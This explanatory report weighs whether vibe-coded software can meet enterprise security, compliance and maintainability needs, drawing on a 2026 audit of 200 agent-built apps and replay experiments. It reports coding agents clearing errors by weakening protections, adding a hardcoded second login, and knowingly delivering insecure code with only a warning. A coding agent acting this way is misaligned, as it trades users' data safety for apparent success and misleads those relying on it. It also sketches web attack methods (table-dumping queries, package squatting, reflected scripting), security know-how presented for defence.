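# Whether vibe-coded software can meet enterprise requirements for security, compliance and maintainability

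## Vibe coding and what companies require of software

In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language, an AI model writes it, and the person accepts the code without reading it closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025, and Collins English Dictionary named it word of the year that November. Companies have since had to decide whether they can rely on such programs for work that involves customer data and legal duties, and whether the code can be maintained for years.

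In his post, Karpathy describes talking to Composer, the AI feature of the code editor Cursor, which ran one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and asking for changes as small as halving the padding on a sidebar. He accepted every change and no longer read the "diffs", the lists of lines added and removed. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back in without comment. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow, and if the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The software author Martin Fowler (2026) reprints the post in *Vibe Coding* and takes its key point to be "forget that the code even exists". Someone who forgets the code needs no programming skill, which explains much of the method's appeal, but cannot notice a fault that does not show on the screen.

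### Three practices under one name

People soon began to use "vibe coding" for any programming with AI help. The developer Simon Willison (2025) objected within weeks in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, though he likes vibe coding and had published more than 80 experiments made that way. If a developer reviews the code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, he calls the work software development, even if a model wrote the code. Fowler calls this practice "agentic programming". In *Vibe engineering*, Willison tried that title as a name for it, but he later settled on "agentic engineering". Both writers distinguish the practice from vibe coding by whether anyone reads the code.

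Vibe coders and developers who review AI-written code usually both use a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to read, write, run and change code over many steps. Vibe coders judge the program only by trying it out, while developers who review the agent's work also judge the code and personally vouch for it.

Companies also run agents inside their normal process. An agent picks up a request and writes a change, which then goes through the same tests, reviewers and approvals as a human programmer's. The safeguard is the organisation's process rather than one developer's care, but a person still may not read the code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, ships most of its own low-risk changes without a human reviewer, its chief executive Harjot Gill told Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. A company can therefore have a full process and still practise something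 close to vibe coding for some changes. "Agent-written code" covers all of these cases, whether or not a person has reviewed the code.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in production software that real users depend on. He compares this to his time as a manager, when he would use another team's service without reading its source code until something went wrong. The comparison bothers him because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also sees a risk that each success will make him trust the agent a little more, until he trusts it at the wrong moment.

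### The path of one change

Most established software companies put each change through a series of steps. For example, a customer of a firm that sells invoicing software might want a button that downloads a year's invoices as a spreadsheet.

The change starts as a short note in a shared list. A product manager decides whether the work is worth doing and describes what the button should do. This step used to stop many requests because engineers' time was expensive. Gill says it no longer does, since anyone can now turn an idea into code, and that everything piles up at review instead. Requests also leave things out. Nobody in the example thinks to write that customers must be able to download only their own invoices. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in prototypes they built by vibe coding. The requirements their tools generated looked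 well structured but often missed qualities such as security, performance and reliability.

Next, a programmer or a coding agent writes the code in a separate copy of the codebase (the product's full source code), so that mistakes don't harm anyone yet. An agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads any errors and tries again.

Automatic tests then run. These are small programs that feed the software a known input and compare the output with the right answer. For example, an account with twelve invoices should produce a spreadsheet with twelve rows. Many companies also use static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known faults without running it. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so if no test logs in as one customer and asks for another customer's invoices, the button can pass them all and still leak data.

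The author now opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that others review before anyone merges it. It shows the altered lines and their purpose. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) says a pull request should also include evidence that the code works, from both manual checks and automated tests. Without that evidence, he argues, the author has only passed the work to people later in the process.

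In review, a second engineer reads the change and asks whether it does what the request intended, whether it fits the rest of the product and what could go wrong. This may be the first time a person asks whose invoices the button can fetch. Review is also the step under the most strain. Kerner reports a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. Although 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which is close to Karpathy's routine except that they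 work with pull requests.

CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells a remedy for the problem the survey describes. Records of work provide better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms, and used differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effect. Agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

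Approving a change means formally recording that it may go in, which is a separate step from reading it. Many companies apply separation of duties, the rule that the author of a change may not be the only one who approves it. Change control is the wider set of rules and records that show who wrote, reviewed, approved and released each change. Agents make it harder to say who filled each of these roles. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it.

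Release puts the merged code on the servers customers use, often for a small group first and with a way to restore the previous version. Engineers then monitor error counts, speed and unusual access, and any fault they find becomes a new request. Many companies keep poor records at this stage. In the LeadDev survey, 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no code review metrics at all.

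In Karpathy's routine, a developer asks an AI model for code, looks at the running program, and skips almost every other step of software development. Someone building a weekend project loses little by skipping those steps.

### Three families of requirement

**Security** concerns who can see or do what. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone see or do something they shouldn't, such as an invoice button that shows a user someone else's records. Testers look for vulnerabilities by attacking the software as a criminal would, and scanning tools search for known ones. Customers also check, mostly by questionnaire. Before a large company buys software, its security staff may ask the seller how it stores passwords, which employees can reach customer data, how quickly it fixes flaws and who reviews its code. To answer the last question honestly, a seller whose code nobody has read would have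 to say so.

**Compliance** means doing what laws, contracts and industry standards require of a company, and being able to prove it. Auditors check whether the company has the controls it describes and whether its staff followed them. Regulators can demand the same evidence and, in many fields, impose fines. A code change with no flaws can still cause trouble in an audit if no record shows who approved it. Government agencies have begun to issue guidance on vibe coding itself.

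**Maintainability** is how easily engineers can change software later without breaking it. Usually the engineers who inherit the code assess this, rather than an outside certifier, and they often discover how maintainable the code is only when they have to change it. Fowler expects vibe-coded software to quickly accumulate technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in design or code create later, and adds that badly structured code hampers AI models as well as people.

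Waseem and colleagues used 2025 tools to vibe-code a platform for analysing and tidying code, and in minutes had what would normally have taken weeks. However, the analysis results did not display correctly. Each time they asked the assistant for a fix, it rewrote existing parts or added new ones, and the codebase grew by hundreds of lines while the fault remained. They eventually read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between the server code and the user interface. This is one team's anecdote, and newer models may well do better, but the repair depended on people who could read the code.

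### How much code agents write, and why buyers care

AI models now write most new code at some of the companies that build them. According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. Both companies sell coding tools, so they are unlikely to be typical. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) reported in April that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less, with startups well ahead of large firms. No one has measured the share across the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). None of these figures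 shows how much code nobody read.

A buyer would want that missing figure. Customers rarely see the source code of what they buy, and even those who do can no longer judge it by its appearance. Willison says that in half an hour he can now produce a project with a hundred commits, a polished introduction and comprehensive tests. It looks the same as one that took careful work, and he cannot tell the difference even among his own projects. He now values evidence of use above tests and documentation. For a large company, he suggests, that means customer-management software that at least two other giant enterprises have used successfully for six months. A buyer of the company that makes the software looks further, through an inspection called due diligence, because it will own the code and have to keep changing it.

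### Where opinions divide

Fowler would limit vibe coding to disposable programs used by their author or a close group who understand the risks. Waseem and colleagues likewise recommend it for internal tools, mock-ups and experiments. Willison is enthusiastic about vibe coding but calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people.

Many engineers accept agent-written code in production if a competent person has reviewed it. Willison's rule in 2025 was to commit nothing he could not explain to somebody else. Strictly speaking, software that meets this rule is not vibe-coded, so someone can accept reviewed agent-written code and also agree with Fowler.

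Gill takes a more permissive view, that code can be released without a human reading it if the other checks are strong enough. His company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for review, the company sends their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill would still send changes to payments, authorisation rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. Anthropic, which has an automated reviewer read each proposed change, looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

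Much of the disagreement is about why people should read the code. If the purpose is to find faults, tests and automated reviewers can take over more of the reading as they improve, and the case for human reading weakens with each generation of models. Osmani gives review other purposes that a passing test suite doesn't serve: judging risk and intent, settling who is accountable, and building a team's shared understanding of its own product.

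## How security flaws get into vibe-coded applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 whole applications that agents had built from scratch and that anyone could visit on the internet. It confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the applications (91.0%) had at least one. Most earlier research had tested AI models on short exercises or on changes to existing codebases, where people had already made the main design decisions.

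### An audit of 200 live applications

Repositories aren't labeled as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two tools. Anthropic's agent Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language requests, adds its name to the pages it generates. The search found 74,800 repositories, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials, documentation and projects that were very small or very large.

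They then looked at each project's commits, the saved sets of changes that make up its history. Coding agents often sign the commits they write. They counted a project as vibe-coded if an agent had made the first commit and written at least 90% of all commits and 90% of all lines. The researchers found that projects below that threshold still contained substantial logic written by people. The rule left 9,041 applications.

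The 90% rule measures who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. An application would also meet the rule if an engineer had reviewed everything an agent wrote and changed little. Such review was probably rare, because the median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files and only about eight days between its first and last commits.

Nearly all of the applications (8,695) were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 984. They sorted projects by tool rather than by model version, so the flaws come from whichever models Claude Code and Lovable were running when people built the sites, up to some point in 2026.

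Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged the many duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI commit had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an outsider's input could reach the flawed code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers inspected each of these and counted it only if both judged it exploitable.

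Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the method's results and found no flaws that it had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application built to contain them.

The researchers rated 18.47% of the flaws critical and 47.30% high. They used a scale from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on web security. One of the worst cases was a platform for healthcare providers that exposed a large volume of customer information. It also had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on its server and take full control of it.

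Three categories accounted for 60.2% of the flaws. Broken access control, which lets people reach data or functions not meant for them, was the largest. It accounted for 339 flaws (28.58%) and affected 64% of the applications, and 261 of those flaws were in code that runs on the server. Injection, in which a program treats text from a visitor as a command, accounted for 199 flaws (16.78%). Authentication failures, which are faults in how a program checks who someone is, accounted for 176 (14.84%). Injection and authentication failures each affected more than half of the applications.

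Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line:

| Lines of code | Applications audited | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Some of the fall in flaws per line may come from auditors overlooking more in a large codebase. Even the smallest applications averaged two flaws each, so a company can't assume an internal tool is safe just because it is small.

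### Eight ways a flaw gets in

Two of the researchers separately labelled how each flaw arose after reading the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, then reconciled their labels. They identified eight failure modes in three classes. In a memory defect, the agent loses track of a security requirement from earlier in the project. In an objective defect, it puts a quick working result ahead of security. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user does not recognise what security requires.

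| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it | 110 | 9.3% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | Temporary code goes live unfinished | 50 | 4.2% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The agent picks an insecure design that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
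| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent builds it | 9 | 0.8% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | Security code relies on something that does not exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that nobody asked for | 658 | 55.5% |
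| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to a user who does not know about it | 72 | 6.1% |

**A new check that never reaches the old routes.** A web server has routes, each of which pairs an address with the function that answers requests sent there. One application in the audit had 11 routes with no protection. The agent later wrote a function called `validateApiKey`, which turns away any request without a key, and attached it to a new group of routes with this line:

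`app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)`

The server runs the check only for addresses that begin with `/api/v1`. Older routes such as `/whisper-transcribe` are outside that group and still respond to anyone who finds them. To avoid this mistake, whoever adds a check has to know the rest of the codebase well enough to find every route that needs it. Agents also make the opposite mistake, adding a new route without a check that all the others have.

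**A temporary login that never checks the password.** In another application, the sign-in function looked up the email address a visitor typed and logged them in to the matching account. It ignored the password because the database did not yet have a field for passwords. The agent left a comment to add the check later, but the application went live without it. Anyone who knew a user's email address could enter that user's account. The login would have appeared to work when the owner signed in with the right details, and an automated test that did the same would have passed. Only a test with a wrong password would have exposed the fault. Forgotten obligations like this one are fairly rare, but the researchers rated 90% of them critical or high severity.

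More than half of the flaws involve a protection that the feature needs to be safe but that the request does not mention. For example, programmers learn to scramble passwords before storing them, and to check permissions on the server because a visitor can alter anything that runs in the browser. An invoice button that lets one customer download another's invoices breaks this kind of rule.

Deng and colleagues give the example of a page that takes a response from outside the application, turns it into text and writes it into the page with `document.write`. The browser treats anything written this way as part of the page, including any code in it. An attacker can therefore put a script in a link. When a victim opens the link, the page writes the script into itself and the victim's browser runs it, with access to whatever the victim can see or do on that site. This attack is called reflected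 cross-site scripting. The page's code leaves out escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text. With ordinary input, the page usually looks the same with or without escaping.

Objective defects are easier to notice in the code, because the agent often explains its shortcut in a comment. In one application, it stored users' login tokens in the browser in Base64, a format that anyone can decode, and commented that this was for a demo. In another, an authentication error blocked sign-in, and the agent worked around it by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. Karpathy's habit of pasting in an error message and accepting whatever makes it go away makes such flaws more likely, because someone looking only at the screen can't tell whether the agent has fixed the error or removed a protection.

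The remaining modes are less common. In one project, the agent followed a direction in its instruction file to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, and the key became public. This cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places and is easy to break. In another project, the agent called an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error, and the application kept storing its secrets without effective encryption.

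The researchers inferred causes from what remained in each repository, which usually did not include the conversations between users and agents. They say this is why they found only nine insecure instructions. Some flaws they classified under hidden security rules may therefore have come from something a user asked for in the chat. Newer models can also introduce these flaws. When the team gave GPT-5.6 models the tasks behind 70 of them, the flaws recurred in about a quarter of the runs.

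### One flaw from the browser to the database

The best-known case of a missing rule is CVE-2025-48757, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It covers websites built with Lovable that let strangers read and change the sites' data.

Most web applications put a server between the visitor and the database, which checks what the visitor is allowed to have and fetches only that. Sites built with Lovable ran almost entirely in the browser, which sent requests straight to a database hosted by Supabase. Each request carried a key, but the key was public by design and identified the site, not the visitor. The only protection against one visitor reading another's data was row-level security, a set of database rules that control which rows each requester may read or change.

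Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival service Replit, found the flaw on 20 March 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, describes the attack without publishing working code. In simplified form, a browser might ask for one user's email address like this:

`GET /rest/v1/users?select=email&id=eq.42`

Anyone can see such requests in the network panel of an ordinary browser. An attacker copies one, removes the part that limits it to a single user, and asks for everything:

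`GET /rest/v1/users?select=*`

The database should check this request twice. Supabase's *Securing your API* distinguishes grants, which determine whether a type of visitor can reach a table at all, from row-level security, which determines which rows that visitor can read or modify. Without a grant, the request fails with a "permission denied" error. Where there is a grant, a rule such as the following one should limit the answer:

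```
create policy "own row only" on users
for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id );
```

This rule lets a logged-in user read a row only if the row's `id` matches that user's identity. A logged-in user who asks for every row gets one row, and a visitor who has not logged in gets an empty list.

On Linkable, the request returned the whole table, including the email addresses of about 500 users. The first check, on table permissions, let everyone through because Supabase's default settings had given every type of visitor permission to read, add, change and delete rows in any new table. Supabase is now changing that default, so that developers will have to choose to expose a table. The second check, row-level security, was missing. Supabase switches it on for tables that people create in its dashboard, but a table created by running a command needs a further command to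 switch it on. Until someone runs that command, anyone with the project's address can read, alter and delete the table's rows, according to Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*.

Turning on row-level security without adding any rules blocks visitors from all of a table's data, including the data the site needs to work. The quickest way to get the site running again is to add a rule whose condition is `true`, which lets every row through, so an agent or user who wants the error to disappear has a strong incentive to write one. Palmer warns against such rules on sensitive tables.

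Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that visited 1,645 sites in Lovable's own showcase, recorded the requests each homepage sent, and tried to change them to return all the data. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports 303 faulty endpoints (addresses that answer requests) on 170 of the sites, about 10.3%. They exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script looked only at homepages and never logged in, so the true number was probably higher.

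Lovable responded in April 2025 with a "security scan", but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. When Palmer rechecked Linkable on 24 May, it had access rules, but they were faulty. The site had moved its data to a new table and appeared to enforce the rules for logged-in users. When Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user, the database again returned everything, including people's email addresses, LinkedIn pages and payment status. It also accepted a new row falsely marking Palmer as having paid.

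Palmer's account should be treated with caution because Replit and Lovable compete, but it has some independent support. An engineer at the software company Palantir separately found the same weakness and posted in April about extracting home addresses and personal debts from several sites. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that this took the engineer 47 minutes.

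The two sides also disagree about who was responsible. In NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Lovable disputes the flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Yet Albergotti quotes an earlier assurance from Lovable that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and also notes that the company recommended a human security review for sensitive data. People who choose such a service because they cannot program are poorly placed to do that review themselves. Deng and colleagues describe the same mismatch more generally, with the agent doing most of the design work while the user remains responsible for securing the result.

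Access rules remained a weak point. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a Lovable-built education application whose login check blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access, which exposed 18,697 user records. A scan that only tests whether a login check exists would pass this application.

Employees can also skip access control by putting an internal tool on the open web. The Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access sells protection against such leaks, but even a much lower count would concern a large company, because its security staff can't test tools they don't know exist.

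### Packages, passwords and published files

Some of the worst leaks come from mistakes in what a project downloads, stores or publishes, even though its code does what the author wanted.

Applications rely on packages, ready-made code that others publish in public registries, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, includes this among the established risks. An invented name normally does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker can find a name that models tend to invent and register a malicious package under it. The next installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer or in the finished product.

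A failed installation alerts developers to an invented package name. Similar errors kept hallucination down to 13 flaws in the 200-application audit. Deng and colleagues explain that most invented functions break something visible, so they disappear during development. An attacker who registers the invented package name removes the error message. The name is still harmless until somebody installs the package, so the rate at which models invent names does not show how often attackers benefit.

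Real packages carry risks as well. Xie (2026) observes in *VibeGuard* that agents often ask for any version of a package, or the latest one, instead of a specific version that someone has checked. If an attacker takes over a popular package, a project set up this way may install the malicious version at its next update. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package. In the audit, 28% of the applications had at least one supply chain flaw, a category that covers outdated packages and secrets left in published files.

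Passwords and keys leak in several ways. For example, an agent often writes a placeholder password into the code so that the program runs, Xie notes, and the user may then replace it with a real one and leave it there. If the repository is public, anyone can read the password. Deleting it from the code later does not help much, because the repository keeps earlier versions, so the owner has to change the password.

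Deng and colleagues found a project in which the agent saved database backups in the project folder and relied on the user to exclude them from the repository. The user did not, and published names, email addresses and scrambled passwords on GitHub. An experienced developer would probably have known to exclude the backups, but nothing in the process ensured that this user did. On the Lovable sites, Palmer's script found keys and tokens for Google Maps, Gemini and eBay at addresses that anyone could call. Thieves can use such keys to run paid AI services at the owner's expense.

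On 31 March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code through a packaging error. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that helps developers trace the compressed code in a finished product back to the original. The map contained all of the original code, roughly 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. A packaging rule that should have excluded the file was missing or incomplete, and a known bug in Bun, the software that built the package, contributed to the error.

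Xie argues that agents are prone to such errors because users ask for things to include and seldom for things to leave out, and because ordinary tests never check the contents of the published package. Xie proposes an automatic check just before release. Xie also calls Claude Code largely vibe-coded, citing its lead developer's statement that the tool wrote all of that developer's contributions. The statement shows that an agent wrote the code, but not that nobody reviewed it. People also forget exclusion lists, and a single leak can't show whether agents forget them more often.

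### Whether people would have done better

Deng and colleagues audited no human-written applications, so their 91.0% figure does not show that agents write less secure software than people. Auditing each site four times with AI might find flaws in most small web projects, whoever wrote them. A company deciding whether to put a particular application into service can ignore this question, since its security testers would reject the application for its flaws. The comparison matters more to a company choosing between agents and programmers, or deciding whether AI-written code needs stricter checks than other code.

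Deng and colleagues' audit found broken access control in 64% of applications, compared with 3.74% in the OWASP industry statistics they cite for comparison. They warn against treating this comparison as a measurement, because OWASP's data cover different software and were collected with different detection methods. Much of the gap may come from how thoroughly each group looked for flaws.

The sample is also narrow, containing only public repositories that carry the marks of Claude Code or Lovable. The main results were similar for both tools, so it is less likely that one tool alone caused the flaws. But a company's private code usually goes through tests and reviews that these eight-day projects probably never had, and the audit can't show how many of the flaws those steps would have caught.

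Most other academic studies also lack a human comparison. Pearce and colleagues found in 2022 that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable, but they had chosen tasks in which a vulnerability was likely, and that version of Copilot is now very old. Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files on GitHub that carried signs of AI authorship. According to the summary in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness, and Python code had the highest rates. This figure can't be compared directly with the audit's 91.0%, which counts applications rather than files. The median application in the audit had 100 files, and one vulnerable file is enough for the whole application to count as vulnerable.

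Reviewers may stop some flawed code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 675 AI-written pull requests that dealt with security, using Semgrep, a static analysis tool. Among those from Cursor, Semgrep found issues in 41.7% of the requests still awaiting a decision and 11.1% of those that maintainers had accepted. The first figure is based on only 12 requests, and the study again has no human-written group for comparison.

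Studies that compare people with and without AI help provide more direct evidence. Jha and colleagues cite research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites similar findings by Ji and colleagues that developers trust AI output too readily, skip critical review, and rate AI code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. Even a model that writes code as safely as a programmer would make software less secure if people stopped checking its code. The findings are less relevant to code that an agent writes alone, because programmers who use an assistant remain in charge. Deng and colleagues call the evidence on AI assistance mixed, since developers can find and correct a model's mistakes in review.

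A starker comparison comes from CodeRabbit, which sells code checks and gains customers if people worry about AI-written code. It reported in December 2025 that AI-generated code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code and 2.74 times as many cross-site scripting issues, according to figures Xie quotes. This is the most direct comparison among these sources, though it describes 2025 models. It also fits the audit, where injection was the second-largest category.

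Veracode, which sells security testing, gives AI models 80 coding tasks and checks whether the resulting code is secure. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models over four years. GPT-5.5 came first among the 11 models added in summer 2026, at 68%. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking by late October. Such rankings are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how AI compares with people because they include no score for programmers on the same tasks.

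Researchers can also trace flaws in released software back to their origin, as a Georgia Tech lab began doing in May 2025. Its researcher Hanqing Zhao explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the team takes a published vulnerability, finds the commit that fixed it, and works back to the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit has an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the code's history to judge whether the AI-written part was at fault. The team traced six newly published CVEs to AI tools in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. By 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 AI-linked CVEs, 43 of them critical or high severity.

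The lab found those 78 cases by scanning 46,831 security advisories, but it could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories. Zhao said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the rest were not necessarily human-written, because the team had only failed to detect AI involvement. Claude Code appears most often in the list partly because it always adds a signature to its work, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The open-source project OpenClaw relies heavily on vibe coding and has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases there because its developers had removed most of the signatures. Zhao estimates that the true total across open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700.

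Missing signatures also make it harder to compare AI-written code with human-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that the two are often interleaved in the same project and that developers do not always disclose their use of AI. Code that researchers classify as human-written may therefore include AI-written code, which would make any real difference look smaller. Besides careless agents, another explanation for the monthly rise in CVEs is that agents are writing more code. According to Zhao, Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a single month. To turn the CVE count into a rate, the lab would need to know how much AI-written code there is, and much of that code has no signature.

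## How far better models and instructions reduce the flaws

After tracing how each flaw arose, Deng and colleagues tested whether a stronger model, a better request or a better harness would have prevented it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. The researchers took 70 of the 1,186 flaws, returned each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked a coding agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back.

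### Replaying 70 flaws

The researchers could replay a flaw only if the earlier state of the repository had survived, they could reconstruct the original task, and they could clearly judge the outcome. They drew the 70 at random from the flaws that met these conditions, covering seven of the eight failure modes. They left out hallucination, which is hard to reproduce.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three GPT-5.6 models from 2026, with its default harness and a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven set-ups changed one thing. For each flaw, all the requests asked for the same feature and none mentioned the flaw. Agents can produce different code from identical instructions, so the team ran every set-up three times on every flaw. With 70 flaws and eight set-ups, that made 1,680 runs, or 210 per set-up.

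| Set-up | Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" | Request says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened harness | Agent also loads a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished | Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check | Request tells the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
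| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Professional | Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, even though the request did not specify which protections to add. Flaws caused by unstated rules fell from 24.2% of runs to 6.1%. Terra could evidently avoid most of these flaws, but it did so more often when the request implied that the code was for real use.

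The hardened harness, which used security instructions published by Osmani, did almost as well. It reduced the rate at which the agent protected one part of a program but not others from 13.3% to 3.3%, but the rate of temporary code going live unfinished stayed at 28.6%. The polished request prevented only six of the baseline's 54 failures and the self-check request only four, so both improvements could be due to chance.

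The detailed professional request did the most harm. After reading the agents' logs, the researchers concluded that the agent followed the technical instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. For example, if a request for the invoice button specifies the route, the database query and the file format, the agent may treat that list as complete and leave out a check on whose invoices the button can fetch. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The finding also matters to companies, because their engineers often write detailed specifications, and a long specification that omits the security rules may be worse than a short request.

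The flaw rate was 13.8 percentage points lower with the middle model, Terra, than with the weakest, but the strongest, Sol, did no better than Terra overall. Sol's rate for insecure shortcuts was 29.0%, against 37.7% for Terra. On unstated security rules, the largest group, each model failed in 16 of 66 runs. Sol did worse on some smaller groups, but two of those contained only four flaws each, so the replay doesn't show that it is less secure overall. Terra could already avoid most of the unstated-rule flaws when the request called for production-ready code, so its baseline failures were probably not due to a lack of ability.

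The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. Often it left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix, which is of little use to a vibe coder. Deng and colleagues propose that the harness should block an agent from finishing a task while a risk it has identified remains unresolved.

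No set-up prevented all 70 flaws, and results also varied by chance. In 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs did not all give the same result, so a company that gets safe code from one trial of an agent on a sensitive feature has learned little about what the agent will do next time.

### From one task to a whole application

An 11% failure rate may sound tolerable for a single task, but an application consists of many. Suppose an agent carries out 20 tasks in which a security mistake is possible, with an 11% chance of a flaw in each. The chance of at least one flaw is

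1 − (1 − 0.11)^20 = 1 − 0.097 ≈ 0.90

so about 90% of such applications would have one. At the baseline rate of 25.7%, nearly all of them would.

The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers chose tasks that had already gone wrong once, and ordinary tasks are likely to be safer. At 1% per task, only 18% of applications would have a flaw. But the researchers checked the replayed runs only for the original flaw or a similar one, so a run that introduced a different flaw still counted as a success.

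The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. In practice, one bad design decision can cause flaws in several features of the same application, so flaws would cluster and more applications would have none. The average would still be 2.2 flaws per application (20 × 0.11). The audit of live sites found at least one flaw in 91.0% of applications, but the match with this example is a coincidence, because 20 tasks is an invented number.

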